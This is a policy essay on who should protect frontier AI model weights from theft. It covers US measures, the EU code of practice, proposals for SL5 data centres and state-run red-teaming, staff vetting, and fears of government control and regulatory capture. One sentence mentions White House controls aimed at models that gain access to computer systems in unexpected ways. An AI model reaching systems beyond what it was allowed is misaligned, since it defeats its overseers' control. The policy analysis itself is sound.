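In late September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Officials met them on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. The White House describes these controls as addressing models that gain access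 to computer systems in unexpected ways, and does not mention theft of the models. The auditor could also check protections against theft, but only if the company asks.

### The European list of attackers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, instead requires developers that sign it to write down which attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers they expect.

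This minimum roughly matches SL3, the level RAND designed against criminal gangs and most insiders. The code's list of attackers does not name foreign intelligence services, but a developer with one of the world's best models could hardly claim not to expect them. The list works like the likely-attacker version of the attacker rule, so the developer can apply it before any attack. The code also sensibly exempts a model if anyone can already download a more capable one, because a thief gains nothing by stealing the weaker one.

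Signing is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act separately requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models. The main weakness is that the developer writes its own list of enemies and can understate their abilities. Nobody outside the company knows enough about its systems to easily prove it wrong.

| Measure | Models it covers | What it requires of developers |
|---|---|---|
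| NSPM-11, paragraph 4(c) | The most advanced American AI | Nothing |
| Section 6601 of the defence act | Advanced AI in general | Nothing |
| Section 1513 of the defence act | Models the Pentagon acquires | Security measures, once the Pentagon puts them into contracts |
| S. 4656, a bill | Every model made by a company that supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon | Reports of theft and attempted theft |
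| White House order, June 2026 | The most powerful new models | Nothing, though they may submit models for review |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The signatories' models | Internal controls and an auditor, by promise only |
| EU code | The most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market | A list of attackers, and protection against them |

No American measure in the table yet makes a developer protect the weights of a model it has not sold to the Pentagon.

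### Proposals to do more

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has published the most detailed plan. Its proposal comes from people who worked on RAND's security levels, and it aims to make SL5 possible within two or three years. Different agencies would do the work that companies cannot do or will not pay for:

- The NSA would share its techniques for finding weaknesses in software with AI developers.
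- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would pay for ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that software does what it should.
- The Commerce Department would trace where every component of AI hardware comes from.
- The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and the logins of real employees. Companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.
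- The Pentagon or the Energy Department would build extremely secure data centres.

The data centres would come last and cost the most. Officials would first study whether existing sites could be converted, then build small pilot centres, and then spend tens of billions of dollars on full-scale ones. The government would own these and private partners would help to run them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories. The pilot centres would run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, a model that proved unexpectedly dangerous after training could also be moved there for safekeeping.

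The Institute for Progress wants the government to create the option of SL5 without necessarily using it, and argues that this alone would not slow AI development. That makes the plan easier to accept, but it solves only part of the problem. The Institute itself points out that a developer that invests heavily in security will fall behind rivals that do not. Public research would make the tools cheaper, but a careful developer would still lose ground by using them.

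Suppose that strong security costs a developer $100m, and that a developer that adopts it alone loses another $400m because its researchers work more slowly than its rivals'. Public research cuts the $100m to $20m. The protection is worth $50m to the developer itself and far more to the public. The developer's total cost would be:

| | Only this developer tightens security | Every developer does |
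|---|---|---|
| Without public research | $500m | $100m |
| With public research | $420m | $20m |

Only the last figure is below $50m. Even then, the developers would need a binding rule, because any one could avoid spending the $20m and take customers from its slower rivals. Research and regulation therefore work much better together than either alone.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues for much more regulation of a few models. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy, does not recommend secrecy lightly. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. For intermediate models, he would require transparency and safety tests, and the state would enforce secrecy around the most sensitive parts, such as the weights. For high-risk models, the government would audit developers' data centres,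 staff would need federal clearances, and both the models and the methods of building them would become state secrets.

Secrecy works better for weights than for methods, because researchers take methods with them when they change jobs and competitors discover many on their own. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites Mozilla's estimate that the best downloadable models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. If that is right, much of what Arnold would classify could become common knowledge within a year. His tiers are still useful because they would concentrate effort on a few models.

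In November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the developers' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Their claim is about who decides how much security is enough, so the government could accept it and still leave developers to do most of the work and pay for it. Nuclear power stations already work this way, with the government setting security requirements that the owners pay to meet.

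Two other proposals address how to bind developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief's article on internal models would make AI an official critical infrastructure sector with its own lead agency, although the security guidelines would remain voluntary. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, would give AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they show they are secure against foreign theft. That would extend the contract rule to companies that want electricity more than government money.

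### The tasks under each rule

The five rules for dividing work between firms and government lead to different ways of protecting model weights, and the results differ most for staff and for measures that matter only against states.

| Task | Who does it now | By attacker | By consequence | By task | By level of threat | By contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting and recording access to weights | Developer | Depends on who the thief turns out to be | Developer, to a legal standard | Developer | Developer | Developer, to the Pentagon's standard |
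| Extra protection against states | Developer, as far as it chooses | Government | Developer, to a stricter legal standard | Developer | Government pays | Developer, to the Pentagon's strictest standard |
| Vetting staff | Developer, without secret records | Government, for suspected foreign agents | Government decides which jobs need it | Developer, with information from agencies | Government, for planted agents | Government, for cleared staff |
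| Warning of state attacks | Intelligence agencies and security firms | Government | No clear answer | Government | Government | Government, for contractors |
| Testing defences with a state's methods | Mostly testers the developer hires | Government | Government can require it | No clear answer | Government | Government |
| Spotting distillation | Developer | Unclear, since a state may not be involved | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
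| Punishing thieves | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government | Government |

The attacker rule fails here too, because a developer has to restrict access to its weights long before it knows who wants them. The contract rule works well, but only for models the government buys. The task rule makes the developer responsible for all protection, including measures that would never repay their cost. The threat-level rule works better because the public would pay the extra cost of defending against a state. But it would also reward developers for building models that states want to steal, so the public's share of the cost has to be small wherever a developer can do the work itself.

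### Protection and control

The most serious objection to government help is that it may give officials power over the developers. The US government already has a lot of such power. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that two of the most capable American models "went dark worldwide" for 18 days in June 2026 because of the government, not for technical or business reasons.

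NSPM-11 combines its offer of help with demands on the government's suppliers. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as a duty to drop AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Paragraph 4(c) does not make help depend on a contract, but a developer that refuses some military work might still hesitate to let the NSA examine its defences.

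An agency that wants a model nobody can switch off may insist on running its own copy, which would give spies another place to steal the weights from. The government would then be responsible for protecting that copy.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the state to take more control whatever developers do. He argues that states have always absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and will absorb AI too because the security risks are real. He worries that trusting this process blindly would put advanced AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees, so he proposes looking for security measures that spread some of the power.

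The June shutdown cuts both ways. It shows that officials are willing to interfere with companies' models on a large scale, so giving them more access is risky. But they did it without any known programme for protecting those companies' weights, so refusing help would not have prevented it. It makes more sense to limit what officials can do with their access:

- A civilian agency could set the security standard and inspect developers, while the intelligence agencies only supplied warnings and testers.
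- The standard could be public, apart from details that would help an attacker.
- Inspectors could have the power to stop training only because of poor security, and a developer could appeal to a court.

Government ownership would make such limits much harder to keep. Buntz reports that Trump said in June his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public a stake. The AI researcher Gary Marcus replied that nobody abroad would trust an American AI company that the government partly owned. A government that both inspected a developer and owned shares in it would also lose money whenever it slowed the developer down for security.

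### Foreign staff

Some people see the developers' own employees as the main danger. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, calls AI companies' employment of foreign nationals a national security threat. She points out that a spy can learn a lot from a company's research plans and partners without stealing a model. The article cites the arrest at OpenAI and the January 2026 conviction of a former Google engineer who stole thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

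The conviction shows that the risk is real, but a ban on foreign staff would be a poor response. Leading developers depend on researchers from abroad, as Brundage and Thiergart both warned, and a foreign state can also bribe or blackmail American citizens. A developer also could not lawfully impose such a ban by itself. American employers generally may not turn down permanent residents, such as the engineer arrested at OpenAI, because of their citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

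Developers can reduce the number of people who need vetting by limiting who can reach the model weights. If only 50 people in a company of several thousand have access, the government can check those 50 thoroughly, regardless of nationality. The Institute for Progress proposes that CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency design the checks, and notes that the nuclear industry already has a similar system. Vetting this small group would not protect research plans, which hundreds of people may need to know, but those plans go out of date quickly.

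To protect their plans, developers will mostly have to rely on ordinary measures such as checking meeting rooms for recorders and telling fewer people about unreleased models.

### Favour to large companies

Strict security may also protect the biggest developers from competition. In September and November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding rules for AI, including independent audits and pauses between models. According to Ya Libnan, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb "fixed costs" that smaller ones cannot. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". But he thinks companies like OpenAI and Anthropic also have commercial reasons to want rules, since cheaper rivals are catching up.

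Sacks is right that the same security programme takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $100m programme would take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company with $50bn a year and half at a start-up with $200m. However, a rule covering only models that have dangerous abilities and are not available to download would not affect most start-ups. A start-up that can raise $1bn to train such a model can probably raise another $100m to protect it.

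The objection is stronger for SL5, where the fixed costs run to tens of billions. Shared data centres would help, because a small developer could rent space instead of building its own, as long as the largest companies do not decide who gets in. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue that AI rules should not put cautious developers at a disadvantage or concentrate power in a few companies, and both are good tests. A common standard passes the first, but it could easily fail the second if the leading developers wrote it for themselves.

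### Thin agencies and foreign developers

The government also needs enough skilled people to do its share. If it tested five developers every three months, as the Institute for Progress suggests, and each test occupied one team for a month, the 20 tests a year would keep nearly two teams of elite hackers busy. The NSA could probably manage that. The plan also assigns work on vetting, software and access controls to CISA, which is already short of staff. In NSPM-11, the White House left CISA out of the partnerships altogether. That is realistic, but it leaves most of the work to agencies with less experience of dealing openly with companies.

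American help also covers only American developers, since NSPM-11 is limited to "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies". A French or British company with an equally good model would have to rely on its own government and, in the EU, on a code that leaves the company to list the attackers it will defend against. Protecting weights is partly a weakest-link problem, because a foreign state that cannot steal them from a company in California may steal them from one in Paris instead. In the memorandum, the White House plans to share with allies its findings about foreign AI that threatens the United States, but it sets out no plan to help them protect their own developers.

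### A division that fits the evidence

The evidence best supports the following division, which uses the consequence rule to choose which models to protect, the threat-level rule to set the standard of protection, and the task rule to divide the work.

| Task | Who should do it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 protection for models with dangerous abilities | Developer, to a legal standard | Developer |
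| SL4 protection for the most dangerous models | Developer, with every rival under the same rule | Developer, except for shared research |
| Research and pilot data centres for SL5 | Government, with developers and chip makers | Mostly taxpayers, with rent from developers that use the centres |
| Vetting people who can reach the weights | Developer chooses them; agencies check them | Government |
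| Warnings about state attacks | Intelligence agencies | Government |
| Inspecting developers | Civilian agency | Developers, through fees |
| Testing defences with a state's methods | NSA and other agencies | Government; the developer pays for repairs |
| Spotting distillation | Developer, with warnings from agencies | Developer |
| Punishing thieves | Government | Government |

The standard should cover internal models as well as those on sale, and should stop applying to a model once anyone can download an equally capable one. Developers should report thefts and attempted thefts within 72 hours, regardless of whom they suspect.

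Paragraph 4(c) could supply much of the government's share, but a legal standard for developers needs more than voluntary partnerships. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments are only a start and that real security needs enforceable standards and independent oversight. Only a law would reach every developer. Section 1513 already lets the Pentagon impose such standards on its suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's condition on grid access could reach developers that sell nothing to the Pentagon, but federal officials would need help from regulators and utilities because they do not run most of the grid.

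This division of work is weakest until SL5 exists, which RAND estimates may not be until around 2029. Public research and pilot data centres would protect later models, but developers are training dangerous ones now. Until SL5 exists, not training such a model may be the only reliable way to keep it from the most capable states.

Inspectors would therefore sometimes have to tell a developer to delay a model, and Wiblin's suggested law would give the government that power. But Trump rejected calls for AI regulation at the United Nations in September, Mint reports, and his administration has urged companies to win the race for superintelligence. If officials lack the power to delay a model, or will not use it, a sufficiently determined foreign state may well get the weights, even if the developer and the government have both done everything listed for them in the table.
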